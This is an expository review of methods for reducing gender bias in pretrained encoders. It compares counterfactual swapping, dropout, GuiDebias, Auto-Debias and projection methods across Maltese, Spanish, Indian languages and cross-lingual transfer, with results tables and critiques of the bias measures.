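Researchers can try to reduce gender bias in a pretrained encoder by training it a little further, on altered text or with an added training goal. Galea and Borg tried four such methods on the Maltese encoders BERTu and mBERTu. Training on gender-swapped text moved BERTu's CrowS-Pairs score close to neutral, but about a quarter of the swapped sentences they checked contained grammatical errors. The other methods had mixed results, and some moved a score further from neutral.

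### Four methods

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of sentences with the gender words swapped. If the text contains "the man who pioneered the church", the copy has "the woman who pioneered the church", so the data includes the same context with both genders. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried two versions in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*. Two-sided CDA trains on the originals and the copies, and one-sided CDA trains on the copies alone. The one-sided version changed the model's associations more but sometimes overcorrected, linking jobs with the opposite gender.

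Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) mostly affects the words on its list of pairs to swap. Webster and colleagues trained a large BERT from scratch on text augmented by swapping pairs such as "man" and "woman", then counted how many completions per template differed significantly by gender. The average fell from 1.0 to 0.1 for gendered nouns, but only from 3.4 to 3.1 for first names, which weren't on the list.

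Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network relies less on any single connection. BERT normally drops 10% of its attention weights, which control how much one word affects another, and 10% of its hidden activations, the values that pass between layers. Webster and colleagues raised these rates to 15% and 20% respectively and trained BERT further on Wikipedia. They expected this to weaken associations between words in a sentence, and several measures of gender association did fall. The method requires no word list, but BERT's score for working out whom a pronoun refers to fell from 0.93 to 0.88. After CDA, the score was 0.92.

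*Compensatory Debiasing For Gender Imbalances In Language Models* (Woo, Nam and colleagues, 2023) introduced GuiDebias, which uses two sets of sentences. It trains the encoder to give the female and male versions of stereotyped sentences similar vectors. It also keeps the vectors of other sentences close to those of the original encoder, to preserve what the encoder has learned about the language.

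Auto-Debias needs word lists but no text. Guo, Yang and Abbasi (2022), in *Auto-Debias*, start with pairs such as "he" and "she" and a list of stereotyped words such as "manager" and "receptionist". A program places a common word between the pronoun and a blank, and compares what the encoder predicts after "he" and after "she". It keeps the prompts with the largest differences, adds another word to each, and repeats the search. The resulting prompts need not be proper sentences. Further training then reduces this quantity, averaged over the prompts:

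loss = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> JSD(*P*<sub>*k*, male</sub> ‖ *P*<sub>*k*, female</sub>)

Here *k* indexes the word pairs, and the two distributions are the encoder's predictions for the stereotyped words. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. Auto-Debias can overcorrect too. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it moved the English encoder ALBERT from 56.87 to 47.86 on the CrowS-Pairs gender test, past the neutral score of 50.

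### Swapping gender in a Spanish sentence

Replacing "he" with "she" usually leaves an English sentence grammatical, but in a language with gender agreement, other words have to change too. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Spanish sentence that means "The German engineer is very skilled".

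| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* |
| Only the noun swapped | *El ingeniera alemán es muy experto* |
| Correct feminine version | *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta* |

Swapping only the noun leaves the article and both adjectives in the masculine. The verb *es* is the same for both genders, but Maltese verbs also change with gender. *Hu jaħdem bħala tabib* means "He works as a doctor". A program that swaps *hu* for *hi* and *tabib* for *tabiba* produces *Hi jaħdem bħala tabiba*, which keeps the masculine verb instead of the feminine *taħdem*. Training on many such sentences could weaken the stereotype but also teach an encoder bad grammar.

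Zmigrod and colleagues developed a program that changes the other words too:

1. A parser finds the grammatical links between words, along with each word's dictionary form, part of speech and gender.
2. The program changes the gender of a noun that refers to a person.
3. A statistical model works out which other words need a new gender.
4. A second model produces the new word forms.

The third step scores each possible set of grammatical tags *m* for the sentence:

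Pr(*m* | *T*, *p*) ∝ Π<sub>(*i*, *j*, *ℓ*) in *T*</sub> *φ*<sub>*i*</sub>(*m*<sub>*i*</sub>) · *ψ*(*m*<sub>*i*</sub>, *m*<sub>*j*</sub> | *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, *p*<sub>*j*</sub>, *ℓ*)

*T* is the set of links between words, *p* gives the words' parts of speech, and *ℓ* is the type of link. The factor *ψ* is high when two linked words agree as the language requires. The factor *φ* is higher when a word keeps its original tag, which discourages unnecessary changes. Once *ingeniero* becomes *ingeniera*, *ψ* outweighs *φ* for *el*, *alemán* and *experto*, so they change too, but *es* stays the same because agreement doesn't require it to change.

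To test the program, native speakers prepared correct versions of 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences. Excluding the swapped nouns, the program got about 90% of Spanish words and 87% of Hebrew words right. But most words in a sentence don't need to change, and the program found only about 74% of the required gender changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. It did poorly on phrases such as *un ingeniero y escritor* ("an engineer and writer") because it couldn't detect that both nouns described the same person.

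Zmigrod and colleagues then trained generative models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages (Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian), with and without swapped copies. The table shows the log-probabilities that the Spanish models assigned to three ways of starting a sentence about a good engineer. Phrases with values closer to zero are more likely.

| Phrase | Original text | Simple swaps added | Grammar-aware swaps added |
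|---|---|---|---|
| *El ingeniero bueno* | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| *La ingeniera buena* | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| *El ingeniera bueno* (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

Simple swaps hardly changed the gap between the two correct phrases, from 3.7 to 3.8. (The paper prints 6.2 for this gap, which doesn't match its own log-probabilities.) They also made the ungrammatical phrase the most likely of the three. Grammar-aware swaps narrowed the gap to 2.0 and kept the ungrammatical phrase unlikely. Across the four languages, they reduced the measured stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. These models were recurrent text generators, so the size of the effect may differ in an encoder such as BERT.

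### The Maltese trials

Galea and Borg used simple swaps of gendered words. They machine-translated an English list of gendered word pairs into Maltese and had a Maltese-speaking linguist correct the translations. They dropped some pairs because two English words had the same translation ("gal" and "chick" both became *tfajla*) and others because Maltese had no equivalent, which left 193 pairs.

Galea and Borg applied the list to about 411,000 Maltese sentences that neither encoder had seen in its original training. The swaps altered 17.4% of them, or roughly 71,500. In a sample of 200 swapped sentences, 25.5% contained grammatical errors. If the sample was representative, about 18,000 of the swapped sentences were faulty, too many to correct by hand. They trained the encoders on the originals and the swapped copies together for five passes.

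For dropout, Galea and Borg used the same sentences without swaps. Both encoders did best with the dropout rates that Webster and colleagues had chosen for English. For GuiDebias, Galea and Borg prepared two datasets. The first was a machine translation of the English sentences, which left some words in English. The second consisted of short Maltese sentences that ChatGPT-4 generated from the corrected word list and that they checked by hand. They also used the second set for Auto-Debias.

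The table shows the results, with CrowS-Pairs scores also given as distances from 50.

| Encoder | Method | CrowS-Pairs score | Distance from 50 | Average SEAT effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTu | None | 55.40 | 5.40 | 0.530 |
| BERTu | CDA | 49.19 | 0.81 | 0.460 |
| BERTu | Dropout | 53.92 | 3.92 | 0.737 |
| BERTu | GuiDebias, checked Maltese data | 55.46 | 5.46 | 0.529 |
| BERTu | GuiDebias, machine-translated data | 57.84 | 7.84 | 0.530 |
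| BERTu | Auto-Debias | 52.78 | 2.78 | 0.495 |
| mBERTu | None | 51.20 | 1.20 | 0.540 |
| mBERTu | CDA | 48.83 | 1.17 | 0.462 |
| mBERTu | Dropout | 50.16 | 0.16 | 0.345 |
| mBERTu | GuiDebias, checked Maltese data | 53.31 | 3.31 | 0.281 |
| mBERTu | GuiDebias, machine-translated data | 51.58 | 1.58 | 0.430 |
| mBERTu | Auto-Debias | 54.56 | 4.56 | 0.341 |

Galea and Borg call CDA the most effective method. The table supports this for BERTu, where CDA gave the lowest values on both tests. For mBERTu, CDA moved the CrowS-Pairs score from 1.20 points above neutral to 1.17 points below, which is no real improvement. Galea and Borg count it as one because they treat a lower score as less biased, even below the neutral score of 50. Dropout did better than CDA for mBERTu on both tests, though mBERTu's original score was already within the range for a neutral encoder.

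The two tests often give conflicting results for the other methods. With Auto-Debias, mBERTu's distance from the neutral CrowS-Pairs score of 50 rose from 1.20 to 4.56 points, but its SEAT effect size fell from 0.540 to 0.341. GuiDebias with the checked sentences gave mBERTu its lowest SEAT value but nearly tripled its distance from 50 on CrowS-Pairs. For BERTu, dropout improved the CrowS-Pairs score but worsened the SEAT result.

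Grammatical gender may explain some of these failures. GuiDebias trains an encoder to give the female and male versions of a sentence similar vectors, and Auto-Debias makes the encoder's word predictions after "he" and "she" more alike. In Maltese, the two versions should differ in their verbs and adjectives, and a blank after "she works as a" should get a feminine noun. Either method could therefore train the encoder against correct grammar. Galea and Borg didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why Auto-Debias worked well on BERTu.

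### Whether the swaps caused the improvement

CDA lowered BERTu's score by 6.2 points, or about 104 of the 1,677 pairs. A change this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But probably only about 320 of the 1,677 pairs concern gender, and if the whole change came from them, BERTu's gender score would have dropped by more than 30 points. More likely, BERTu's answers also changed on pairs about other topics, such as race and religion, which gender swaps should affect much less.

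Five more passes through Maltese text could have changed those answers even without the swaps. Galea and Borg didn't report results for an encoder trained on the same sentences with no swaps and normal dropout. The closest comparison is their dropout experiment, which used the unswapped sentences and lowered BERTu's score by only 1.5 points. This suggests that the swaps contributed, but the higher dropout may have had its own effects.

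Plots of the word vectors also suggest that CDA didn't completely remove BERTu's gender associations. *Tabib* and *tabiba*, the masculine and feminine words for a doctor, stayed far apart, and professional adjectives still lay closer to the masculine form. The position of the adjectives is more relevant than the distance between the nouns, which is weak evidence of bias because an encoder has to tell the two nouns apart to choose the right verb.

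### Conflicting results in English

Galea and Borg also ran the four methods on English BERT and mBERT, using English data. The table gives the distance from 50 on CrowS-Pairs and the average SEAT effect size.

| Method | BERT, distance | BERT, SEAT | mBERT, distance | mBERT, SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.50 | 0.620 | 2.53 | 1.030 |
| CDA | 5.60 | 0.752 | 0.72 | 0.563 |
| Dropout | 7.15 | 0.538 | 3.12 (below 50) | 0.314 |
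| GuiDebias | 3.08 | 0.543 | 3.54 (below 50) | 0.367 |
| Auto-Debias | 4.05 | 0.772 | 7.36 | 0.828 |

In English, CDA and Auto-Debias brought BERT closer to neutral on CrowS-Pairs but increased its SEAT effect size. Galea and Borg write that CDA lowered both measures in English, but this is true only of mBERT. Dropout and GuiDebias greatly reduced mBERT's SEAT effect size but pushed its CrowS-Pairs score past neutral. Because the two tests also disagree in English, complex grammar can't be the only reason they disagree in Maltese.

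Published results for the same method can show opposite effects, even on the same test. *Official scripts for "Compensatory Debiasing for Gender Imbalances in Language Models"* includes the GuiDebias developers' own figures for BERT. The next table compares average SEAT effect sizes from three sources.

| Method | Guo and colleagues | *Official scripts* | Galea and Borg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
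| CDA | 0.25 | 0.722 | 0.752 |
| Dropout | 0.42 | 0.765 | 0.538 |
| Auto-Debias | 0.14 | 0.529 | 0.772 |
| GuiDebias | – | 0.196 | 0.543 |

Guo and colleagues' starting value is lower than the others, so their set-up must have been different, and only the direction of change is comparable. Auto-Debias reduced the effect in its developers' tests and in the GuiDebias team's, but increased it in Galea and Borg's. GuiDebias worked much better for its developers than for Galea and Borg. Other developers who apply these methods to a new language shouldn't expect to match the published results.

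Debiasing can also make an encoder worse at language. In the GuiDebias team's English tests, all four methods left the average score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, at about 76%. However, Auto-Debias lowered a separate score for preferring meaningful completions to meaningless ones from 84.2 to 74.1. The Maltese trials had no comparable check. Galea and Borg leave the effect of debiasing on applied tasks, such as recognising names and classifying sentiment, to future research, so nobody yet knows whether the debiased BERTu handles Maltese as well as the original.

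### Job titles in English and German

In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) swapped gender words and first names in GAP, a collection of 4,454 Wikipedia passages, replacing the original text instead of adding swapped copies. They then trained English BERT on the changed text for three passes.

They measured the effect with five templates, 18 words for people and 60 jobs. They used US statistics to choose jobs that were mostly female, mostly male or balanced. They applied the log probability bias score to the person words, so a positive score means the job makes the word more likely.

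| Jobs | Words for women, before → after | Words for men, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly female | 0.50 → 0.36 | −0.68 → −0.14 |
| Balanced | −0.35 → 0.20 | 0.05 → 0.07 |
| Mostly male | −0.83 → 0.13 | 0.16 → 0.21 |

For mostly male jobs, the gap between BERT's associations with women and with men shrank from 0.99 to 0.08. For mostly female jobs it shrank from 1.18 to 0.50, so BERT still linked these jobs with women. For balanced jobs, a gap of 0.40 in favour of men became a gap of 0.13 in favour of women. Bartl and colleagues suggest that their swapped text may have contained slightly more female words than male words. They didn't report a comparison with training on the original GAP passages, which might also have reduced the bias because GAP was balanced by gender before the swaps.

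Bartl and colleagues describe the swapping only for English and report no German scores after debiasing, although later papers, including Galea and Borg's, describe the method as less successful in German. Their measure of bias didn't work in German because job titles are marked for gender. In *Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau* ("My mother, the firefighter"), the feminine job title makes *Mutter* more likely whatever the stereotype. Words for women averaged between 2.05 and 2.14 in all three groups of jobs, and words for men between 1.34 and 1.46. Because the measure gives nearly the same results for nurses and firefighters, it can't show whether debiasing has worked.

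### Translated data for six Indian languages

Another way to avoid agreement errors is to swap the words in English and then translate the sentences. In *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023) selected 20,000 English Wikipedia sentences with keywords related to India, swapped words using 193 word pairs and pairs of Indian names, and machine-translated the results into Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi.

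Their test consisted of 14 DisCo templates, such as "[name] likes to ___". They machine-translated the templates, with separate versions for women and men where the verb required it, and native speakers corrected the translations. These native speakers were all male colleagues in their mid-20s, a narrow group to review a test of gender bias. The number of name pairs ranged from 19 in Tamil to 164 in Hindi. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of completions significantly associated with gender.

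The table shows the average score for the six languages after training on different sets of swapped data. IndicBERT is a multilingual encoder for Indian languages.

| Swapped training data | XLM-R | mBERT | IndicBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| English only | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The tested language | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The tested language and English | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
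| All six Indian languages | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| All six and English | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Debiasing with data in the tested language alone reduced bias only slightly. Adding data in English or the other Indian languages usually reduced it more, and Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that data in one language can help debias another from a similar culture. But the amount of data may matter as much as the relationship between the languages, since the six-language set was about six times as large as the set for one language.

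The effect also varied widely by language. Training on all six languages lowered XLM-R's score from 0.92 to 0.61 in Punjabi but only from 0.94 to 0.87 in Bengali. In Marathi, the same data raised mBERT's score from 0.71 to 0.88. Even the best average, 0.73, means nearly three-quarters of the completions still differed by gender. Some of those differences may be legitimate, because a completion can have masculine and feminine forms.

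Vashishtha and colleagues also tried self-debiasing, which changes an encoder's predictions without retraining it. The method adds a prompt that encourages discriminatory answers, then suppresses the words that the prompt makes more likely. With prompts in the tested language, the average score rose for all three encoders (from 0.83 to 0.89 for IndicBERT, for example). On a different test in eight high-resource languages, including German and Arabic, self-debiasing usually reduced bias in monolingual encoders but tended to increase it in XLM-R. The choice between a monolingual and a multilingual encoder may therefore affect which debiasing methods work.

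### Trials since 2025

Apart from the Maltese trials, no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have retrained an encoder on data in a low-resource language to reduce gender bias. Zhou and Lu included Thai and Indonesian in their tests, but their debiasing data were in English.

CDA has continued to work well on English encoders. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* reports that further training on gender-balanced text reduced BERT's bias score from 1.27 to 0.08 for "he" and "she", and from 2.51 to 0.36 for "his" and "her". Performance on applied tasks didn't get worse. The score compares the probabilities of gendered words, the same words that CDA swaps, so a large drop is easier to achieve than on a test that uses other words.

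Suitable data can be hard to collect. In *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali*, Reaj, Das Gupta and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 100 biased English sentences and 100 biased Chinese sentences into Bengali. One of the researchers judged that only 24% of the English ones and 33% of the Chinese ones were still biased and made sense in a Bengali context. The difficulty matters most for methods that need stereotyped sentences, such as GuiDebias, and less for CDA, which can use any text about people.

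Generating text was more productive. Reaj and colleagues had a GPT model write 1,800 English sentences, and six reviewers rejected 8% of a sample of 300 as irrelevant to Bangladesh. But the generated sentences were repetitive and culturally shallow. The researchers also collected examples in rural and low-income communities, where participants struggled with the formal instructions and unfamiliar technology. They judged about 30% of that material culturally unsuitable.

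### What a language community needs

Gender swapping starts with a word list, and a translated English list isn't enough. A list for Maltese should include names and both forms of job titles, and either the list or the software has to handle verbs and adjectives. The list also needs the words people use in everyday speech. Reaj and colleagues found that Bengali translations often used formal words such as *shikkhok* for a teacher where speakers would use the English word "teacher".

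Grammar-aware swapping requires a parser and text with grammatical annotations. Zmigrod and colleagues trained their system on between about 5,200 and 14,600 annotated sentences per language, and many small languages lack that much annotated text. A community without such data could swap fewer sentences and have native speakers check them. At 15 seconds a sentence, checking all 71,500 Maltese swaps would take about 300 hours, while checking 10,000 would take about 42. Reviewers could discard faulty sentences instead of correcting them. Nobody seems to have tested whether a small, clean set works better than a large one with errors.

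The reviewers should include women and people of different ages and backgrounds, since they decide which sentences count as stereotypes. The text should also be varied. Legal and parliamentary documents are often the easiest to obtain in a low-resource language, but they may contain little about the everyday situations in which gender stereotypes appear.

A community testing the result needs at least a CrowS-Pairs score for the gender pairs alone, a second measure such as SEAT, and a check that the encoder still handles the language well. It also needs a copy of the encoder trained on the same text without the swaps. If that copy's scores change as much as the debiased encoder's, the swaps have made no difference.

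## Debiasing in one language and measuring in another

English has the word lists and text that low-resource languages often lack, so researchers have tried debiasing multilingual models with English data and testing them in other languages. Bias scores often fall in those languages too, especially with methods that remove a gender direction from the model's vectors. But most of this research covers languages with plenty of text, and debiasing with English data can make a model worse at the other language.

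### How a change could cross languages

An encoder starts by looking up a vector for each token. English and Thai have few tokens in common, so adjusting the vector for "nurse" does little to a Thai sentence. But the layers that process these vectors are the same for every language. If further training on English changes their weights, Thai sentences pass through the changed weights too. Debiasing by gender swapping (CDA) or higher dropout could transfer from English to Thai in this way.

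Projection methods use text in one language, the debiasing language, to estimate a direction that separates male vectors from female ones. They then remove this direction from the encoder's output vectors in any language, without changing its weights. This helps in the evaluation language, where researchers test the result, only if gender differences in that language lie along a similar direction.

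In *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2020) argue that removing bias from a model is largely independent of language, even though languages express gender differently. Most German nouns for people are grammatically masculine or feminine, while Chinese nouns are not, but a multilingual encoder could link nurses with women in the same way in both languages.

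### Three ways to find a gender direction

All three projection methods in these studies remove a direction in the same way. If *v* is a gender direction of length 1 and *h* is a vector from the encoder, the corrected vector is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

The inner product *h* · *v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*, and the formula subtracts that multiple of *v* from *h*. The methods differ in how they find *v*.

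SentenceDebias, which Paul Pu Liang and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from word pairs such as "man" and "woman". Zhou and Lu describe the steps:

1. Software finds sentences that contain the words and makes a copy of each with the gender swapped.
2. The encoder turns both versions into vectors.
3. The software subtracts the average of each pair, which leaves only the difference between its two versions.
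4. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these differences vary most. The first one, or the first few, become the directions to remove.

INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to tell male vectors from female ones, then removes the direction the classifier relied on. It repeats this many times, training a new classifier on what is left each time, so it also removes directions that only weakly separate male from female vectors.

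DensRay, which Liang and colleagues adapted for encoders, looks for a single direction. Leaving out two weighting factors, it chooses the *v* that maximises

Σ<sub>different gender</sub> (*v* · *d*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ<sub>same gender</sub> (*v* · *d*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *d* is the difference between the vectors of two words. The first sum is large if male and female words lie far apart along *v*, and the second is small if words of the same gender lie close together. A formula gives the answer without repeated training.

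An example in two dimensions shows why alignment matters. Suppose the direction estimated from English data is (1, 0). Removing it sets the first number of every vector to zero. The table applies this to invented vectors for "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse" in two other languages.

| Language | "He" before | "She" before | Distance before | "He" after | "She" after | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
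| Well aligned with English | (1.0, 2.1) | (−1.0, 1.9) | 2.01 | (0, 2.1) | (0, 1.9) | 0.20 |
| Poorly aligned | (0.1, 3.0) | (−0.1, 1.0) | 2.01 | (0, 3.0) | (0, 1.0) | 2.00 |

The two sentences end up almost in the same place in the first language but stay as far apart as before in the second. The first number may also have encoded something other than gender in the second language, in which case the encoder has lost that useful information and kept its gender difference.

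If *c* is the cosine of the angle between the two languages' gender directions, the share of the difference that remains is √(1 − *c*<sup>2</sup>), which is 44% even when *c* is 0.9.

### How much of the gender direction languages share

*Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* measured this alignment in mBERT using short biographies in English, French and Spanish. The researchers averaged each biography's token vectors and trained a classifier to predict the person's gender. They then ran INLP for 100 rounds in one language and checked how well a classifier could still predict gender in all three languages.

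The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The last column shows the share of the more common gender, which is the accuracy a classifier would get by always predicting that gender.

| Biographies | Before | English directions removed | French directions removed | Spanish directions removed | Always guessing the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3 | 53.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 | 53.7 |
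| French | 97.8 | 95.1 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 71.5 |
| Spanish | 85.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 72.5 | 72.6 |

INLP removed everything the classifier could use when debiasing and measurement were in the same language, but almost nothing when they were in different languages. Yet a classifier trained on English biographies and applied unchanged to French ones was right 96% of the time.

The cosines between the languages' directions explain both results. The first direction that INLP found in English had a cosine of 0.777 with the first in French, and the second and third pairs had cosines of 0.597 and 0.453. The average absolute cosine over all pairings of the 100 directions was only 0.037. One shared direction is enough for a classifier to work in both languages, but a classifier can still detect gender from the directions specific to French after the English ones are removed. Even the first pair is only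 partly aligned. If French gender differences lay exactly along the first French direction, removing the first English one would leave 63% of their length.

This doesn't rule out that debiasing transfers. The biographies contain pronouns and other explicit signs of gender, which an encoder has to track to handle grammar. A weaker gender signal might reduce stereotyping even if a classifier can still detect it. The researchers used INLP to study the vectors and did not measure bias.

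### From English to Chinese

Liang and colleagues collected 5,000 Wikipedia occurrences of 23 masculine and 23 feminine English words, such as "father" and "sister". They used DensRay to find a gender direction in every layer of mBERT, then removed it. They measured bias with the sentence "___ is a [job]", using about 300 jobs in English and in Chinese, where the written pronouns for "he" and "she" differ.

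The gap in the table is the average absolute difference between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she". The last two columns show the combined probability of the two pronouns.

| Encoder and test language | Gap before | Gap after | "He" or "she" before | "He" or "she" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, English | 1.98 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| mBERT, English | 1.66 | 1.33 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| mBERT, Chinese | 1.39 | 1.22 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

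A gap of 1.39 means that one pronoun is typically about four times as likely as the other, and 1.22 means about 3.4 times. The English direction reduced the Chinese gap by only 12%. The change of language was probably only part of the reason, since the method also reduced mBERT's gap in English by just 20%, compared with 82% for the monolingual BERT.

Debiasing seems to have had a side effect in Chinese, where mBERT became about half as likely to predict "he" or "she". For the Chinese version of "___ is a performer", the probability of "he" fell from 16% to 9% and that of "she" from 23% to 9%. This made the two equal but cut their combined probability from 39% to 18%. Liang and colleagues found little loss in performance when they tested debiased monolingual BERT on several English language tasks, but they reported no such tests for mBERT in Chinese.

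### Every pairing of four languages

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, ran the broadest comparison of methods on an encoder. They debiased mBERT with data in English, French, German or Dutch and tested each version in all four languages, for 16 pairings. They used the three projection methods, CDA and dropout. For CDA and dropout, they trained mBERT further on 10% of the debiasing language's Wikipedia.

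Reusens and colleagues tested on three random samples from CrowS-Pairs, with matching French, German and Dutch translations. The published scores imply that each sample had 40 pairs for each type of bias (gender, race and religion). Reusens and colleagues chose this size because scores on the samples correlated reasonably well with scores on the full English set.

They measured the average distance from 50, which was 11.1 points before debiasing. The table shows how much this distance changed with each debiasing language, calculated from their published scores. A negative number means less bias.

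| Debiasing language | SentenceDebias | Dropout | DensRay | INLP | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −10.7% | +2.4% | −8.2% | −6.4% | +21.3% |
| French | −8.8% | −12.1% | −5.0% | +6.1% | −0.6% |
| German | −23.3% | −13.5% | −9.5% | −2.5% | −4.8% |
| Dutch | −10.1% | −17.6% | −5.7% | −1.6% | −15.2% |

Reusens and colleagues report average reductions in bias across all pairings of 13.21% for SentenceDebias, 10.21% for dropout, 7.1% for DensRay and 1.11% for INLP. CDA increased bias very slightly, by 0.16%. Even with SentenceDebias, the average distance fell only from 11.1 points to 9.6.

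These averages include the four pairings in which the debiasing and evaluation languages are the same. When the two languages differed, SentenceDebias reduced the distance by an average of 14.9%, compared with 8.2% when they matched. Using another language's data was therefore no less effective on this test.

### Gender on its own

The averages across gender, race and religion also understate how well the projection methods worked on gender. The understatement is largest for DensRay, because Reusens and colleagues applied it only to gender and counted race and religion as unchanged. The next table gives the CrowS-Pairs scores for the gender pairs after debiasing with English data.

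| Evaluation language | None | SentenceDebias | DensRay | INLP | Dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 49.2 | 51.1 | 50.8 |
| French | 50.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 60.8 | 59.7 |
| German | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| Dutch | 56.3 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 54.1 | 57.5 | 56.6 |

Projection looks clearly better than retraining in these results. Across all 16 pairings, the gender scores were on average 4.7 points from neutral before debiasing. The projection methods reduced this distance to 1.5 points (SentenceDebias), 2.0 (DensRay) and 2.4 (INLP). Of the retraining methods, CDA reduced it only to 4.3, and dropout increased it to 5.1.

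The samples are too small for much confidence in this ranking. A neutral encoder would score between about 41 and 59 on 120 pairs, and the true range is wider because the same pair can appear in more than one sample. Before debiasing, only the German score was outside that range. SentenceDebias lowered it by about 11 pairs, which would be statistically significant only if the encoder changed its preference on fewer than about a quarter of the pairs.

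mBERT was already close to neutral on gender in English and French, so debiasing could hardly improve it there and sometimes overcorrected. INLP with English data moved the French score from 50.8 to 45.6. SentenceDebias with Dutch data moved the Dutch score from 56.3 to 47.1. Reusens and colleagues found that overcorrection was common when the debiasing and evaluation languages were the same, so the best debiasing language was often a different one. For Dutch, it was French.

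Over the three kinds of bias together, English ended up further from neutral with every method and debiasing language. Some of this was overcorrection, but CDA with English data also strengthened an existing preference, raising the English score for religion from 60.0 to 75.3.

Reusens and colleagues didn't test how well mBERT handled any of the languages after debiasing. German adjectives and French participles change form with gender, so a projection that removes gender from the encoder's last layer could cause more agreement errors, and CrowS-Pairs wouldn't necessarily reveal them.

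### Retraining on Dutch

CDA and dropout both worked best with Dutch data. Reusens and colleagues suggest that further training on Dutch teaches mBERT less biased associations and makes it more familiar with the language. They recommend using the lowest-resource language for methods that involve further training.

Dutch had the least text of the four languages in mBERT's pretraining, but it isn't a low-resource language in the usual sense. It has several monolingual encoders, and mBERT was pretrained on its large Wikipedia. Maltese, by contrast, wasn't in mBERT's pretraining at all. With only four languages to compare, Dutch could have come first for an unrelated reason. One possibility is the amount of training, since 10% of the Dutch Wikipedia is much less text than 10% of the English one.

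CDA brought BERTu close to neutral in the Maltese trials, where the debiasing and evaluation languages matched. Its poor average seems to conflict with that result, partly because the average includes cases where the languages differ. When they matched, CDA reduced mBERT's distance from neutral by 10% in French, 17% in Dutch and 32% in German. English was the only language that got worse, with the distance rising from 6.1 points to 13.4, mostly because of the religion pairs.

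The type of encoder may explain some of the remaining difference, since the same Maltese swaps didn't help the multilingual mBERTu. Vashishtha and colleagues also found that CDA with English data alone did little for three multilingual encoders in six Indian languages. The experiments differ in their text, number of training passes and kinds of bias, so we can't tell from them which of these matters most.

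### Thai and Indonesian

Zhou and Lu tested transfer to two languages that they class as low-resource. They debiased XLM-R with 514,084 English Wikipedia articles and measured the change in five languages, using their normalised bias score (NBS). For SentenceDebias, they removed one direction from the last layer. The table shows the percentage reduction in NBS.

| Evaluation language | SentenceDebias | CDA | Dropout |
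|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.42 | 12.69 | 9.55 |
| Chinese | 37.96 | 5.29 | 2.67 |
| Russian | 23.86 | 6.30 | 4.96 |
| Thai | 34.33 | 3.86 | 4.61 |
| Indonesian | 22.93 | 5.06 | 5.13 |

Zhou and Lu print these numbers with minus signs, which would mean increases under their formula, but they discuss them all as reductions.

SentenceDebias worked at least as well in the other languages as in English. Zhou and Lu suggest that the languages share a bias direction, so the English direction is a good approximation of the Thai one. CDA and dropout had much larger effects in English than in the other languages. Outside English, CDA did little better than dropout, which uses ordinary text, so CDA's word swaps may have had almost no effect in Thai or Indonesian.

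The meaning of a reduction is less clear, because NBS ignores which of the two sentences in a pair the encoder prefers. In the invented cases below, positive numbers are preferences for the stereotyped sentence. The reduction is the same in all three cases if the score's divisor doesn't change.

| Preferences in two pairs, before | After | CrowS-Pairs score | Reduction in NBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, +3 | +2, +2 | 100 → 100 | 33% |
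| +3, −3 | +2, −2 | 50 → 50 | 33% |
| +3, +3 | −2, −2 | 100 → 0 | 33% |

In the first case, the encoder still prefers every stereotype, but less strongly. In the second, it had no overall preference to begin with, and in the third, debiasing overcorrected. Zhou and Lu report only the reduction, so we can't tell which case is closest to what happened in Thai.

The bias score could also fall because the encoder got worse. If removing a direction makes the encoder's predictions less sensitive to the rest of the sentence, the two versions of a sentence get more similar scores whatever they are about. Removing an unrelated direction and measuring again would help rule this out.

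The reductions also combine gender with race, nationality and religion. If they apply to XLM-R's average scores, its Thai score would fall from 63.4 to about 42, still above its English score before debiasing (37.1). This trial is the most direct evidence of transfer to low-resource languages, but it doesn't show that XLM-R's gender stereotypes in Thai became weaker.

### Adapters

Retraining a whole encoder can damage what it has learned. Developers can instead train adapters, which are small networks placed inside each layer, while keeping the original weights fixed. If the adapters cause problems, developers can remove them.

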